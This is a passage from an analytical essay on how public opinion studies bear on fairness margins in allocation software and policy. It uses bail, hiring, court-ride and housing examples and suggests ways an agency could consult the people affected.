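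Liberals were more likely to mention racial groups, women and LGBTQ+ people. In the bail experiment, white participants were less likely than others to mention racial groups. The researchers think such differences help explain why people disagree about software that favours the marginalised, since people who don't see a group as wronged will see favouring it as plain discrimination. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test whether participants who mentioned more groups also rated the software higher. It also can't be the whole explanation, because most participants named a racial group, but participants on average preferred equal treatment.

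When an agency asks people about a margin, it should name the group that would benefit. Two people who both support "helping the disadvantaged" may have different groups in mind, and would disagree once the agency named one.

### How large a preference people want

The hiring and bail experiments test the direction of a preference but not its size, since "more likely to recommend" could mean a lead of one point or fifty. Their descriptions also compare people with similar qualifications, whereas a five-point margin in the housing example selects people in D with estimates of 0.54 ahead of people in C with estimates of 0.71. Someone who accepts a preference between similar applicants might well reject one between applicants whose estimates differ this much.

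In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) asked 136 Americans what share of a government's free rides to court should go to Black clients. Missing a court date can lead to jail. The survey described an imaginary place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents live further from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. The policy that gets the most people to court therefore gives Black residents fewer than half of the rides. Participants chose from a list of policies, including some that gave Black clients more than half.

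The vast majority of respondents were willing to have more people jailed overall so that Black clients could have more rides. On average, both Democrats and Republicans chose to give Black clients about 50% of the rides. Democrats were more likely to choose a share above 50%, but opinions varied widely within both parties.

Giving Black clients more than 50% of the rides is a positive margin. If there were enough rides for 30% of clients, giving Black clients 55% of them would mean selection rates of 33% and 27%, a lead of six points. The average of 50% doesn't show that most people want equal rates, because it would have been the same if half the participants had chosen 40% and the other half 60%. With only 136 participants, the share who wanted a lead is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, and by more within each party.

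The two studies also use different ideas of equality. In the hiring and bail experiments, equal treatment meant that similar people had the same chance. In the survey about rides, parity meant that each group got the same number of rides. The two ideas conflict in the housing example, because using one cut-off for everybody leaves D well behind. An agency therefore has to ask which kind of equality people want before it cites the popularity of "equal treatment" for or against parity.

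According to Son Hing and colleagues, several earlier studies of affirmative action found that people like a programme less the more weight it gives to group membership and the less it gives to merit. Psychologists disagree about whether this is mainly because people care about merit or because they don't want the group to gain so much. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, belief in merit predicted opposition to a programme that overrode merit, but prejudice did not. Prejudice did predict opposition to a programme that respected merit.

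Kravitz and Klineberg (2004), in *Predicting Affirmative Action Attitudes*, found that the stronger an affirmative action plan was, the more closely people's attitudes followed their race and what they expected to gain or lose. Racial prejudice and political views mattered most for plans of intermediate strength. Raising a margin from five points to twenty might therefore turn a mainly political disagreement into one between those who gain and those who lose.

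People may not be able to tell from a rule's description how strong it is. The plan that Son Hing and colleagues described gives absolute priority to anyone in the favoured groups above a minimum standard, so its effect depends on the minimum. If the housing agency used this plan with a minimum estimate of 0.5, it would select 37.5% of D and 25% of C. With a minimum of 0.3, it would select 62.5% of D and about 8% of C. The wording is almost the same, but D's lead grows from 12.5 points to 54. People who don't get details of a programme often assume that it uses quotas or overrides merit, so an agency with a small margin has good reason to publish it.

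### What agreement can and cannot show

Suppose every applicant to the housing agency votes for the rule that gives their own group the better chance. The five-point margin loses to equal selection rates by 600 votes to 400. If D had 600 applicants and C had 400, the margin would win by the same amount. The reasons for the margin are the same in both cases, so the vote can't show whether it is justified. Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection likewise depends on how strong people's objections are, not on how many people object.

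Surveys of the general public avoid some of this self-interest, because most respondents will never apply. But respondents also have less reason to think hard about their answers, and they don't bear the rule's burdens. The racial division in the bail experiment shows how hard such answers are to interpret. Participants who weren't white may have been more favourable because they expected people like them to gain, or because they knew more about how courts treat people like them. The second explanation would be a reason to give their views more weight, but we can't tell from the ratings which is right.

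What people say is still useful evidence on narrower questions. If applicants in D say that neighbours would look down on them for getting a home through a preference, the agency should count that as a harm. If most people misunderstand the rule after reading the agency's explanation, the explanation has failed. Strong opposition also makes a later government more likely to abolish the margin, which matters if the margin needs ten rounds to clear a debt.

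Lima and colleagues suggest that designers could emphasise justice, rather than the preference for a group, when they present software that favours a disadvantaged group. An agency can reasonably give its reasons first, but if its description hides the preference, it can't tell whether people who accept the margin would still accept it if they knew about the preference.

### Consulting the people affected

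Some researchers who design housing policies already consult people who know the system. *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data*, for example, lets the policy take race into account because the project's community advisory board had asked for special accommodation for historically disadvantaged people.

That was a reasonable response, but the advice would also fit a five-point margin, more homes, or help with finding landlords. A board can say that a group needs more than equal treatment without saying how much more, so an agency that wants advice on the size of a margin has to offer specific options. Board members also aren't a representative sample of applicants.

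The menu in the survey about rides is a good model. The version below uses the housing example. It treats each estimate as the chance that someone will still have a home after two years if given a place, and assumes that nobody without a place will have a home then.

| Option | Homes for C's 600 applicants | Homes for D's 400 applicants | People housed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218 | 82 | 237 |
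| 2 | 180 | 120 | 235 |
| 3 | 168 | 132 | 233 |
| 4 | 156 | 144 | 230 |
| 5 | 132 | 168 | 224 |

Option 2 is parity, and options 3 to 5 are margins of five, ten and twenty points. People can choose between these without knowing what a margin constraint is. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues showed some participants their menu in ascending order and others in descending order, so that the first option wouldn't influence the average. But reversing the order doesn't stop people from favouring the middle of a list, so the agency should also vary which options it includes.

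Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also suggest showing policymakers comparisons and working out from their choices how much weight they give to equality. Software could then find the best policy for that weight. But the standard version of their formula penalises any difference in spending between groups, whichever group is ahead, so it can't represent the view of someone who would prefer option 3 to option 2 even if both housed the same number of people. To represent that view, the agency would have to set a different target for each group, which the researchers' method allows.

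The agency could use one survey to test how the stated reason and an end date affect support. It might tell a random half of the participants that the margin corrects estimates that are too low, and the other half that it compensates for past exclusion, provided it is considering both reasons. It could also tell a separately chosen random half that the margin ends after ten rounds. About 780 participants would usually be enough to detect a ten-point difference in support from either change, for example from 50% to 60%.

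The agency should use the survey to ask everyone affected whether to aim for equal results and how many lasting homes are worth giving up for them, because these are questions of value. It shouldn't ask whether D's estimates are too low or what margin would produce equal results. Those are matters of evidence that a vote can't settle, though applicants can help by pointing out errors in the records.

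The agency should publish the answers from C and D separately, include people it turned away in earlier rounds, and say beforehand how it will use the results. If most people in D choose option 4 and most people in C choose option 2, averaging them to get option 3 would only produce a compromise. The agency would do better to ask people on each side for their reasons and reply to them in public. It should answer a good objection, such as the one from the applicant in C who sleeps in a car, even if nobody else in the survey raises it.
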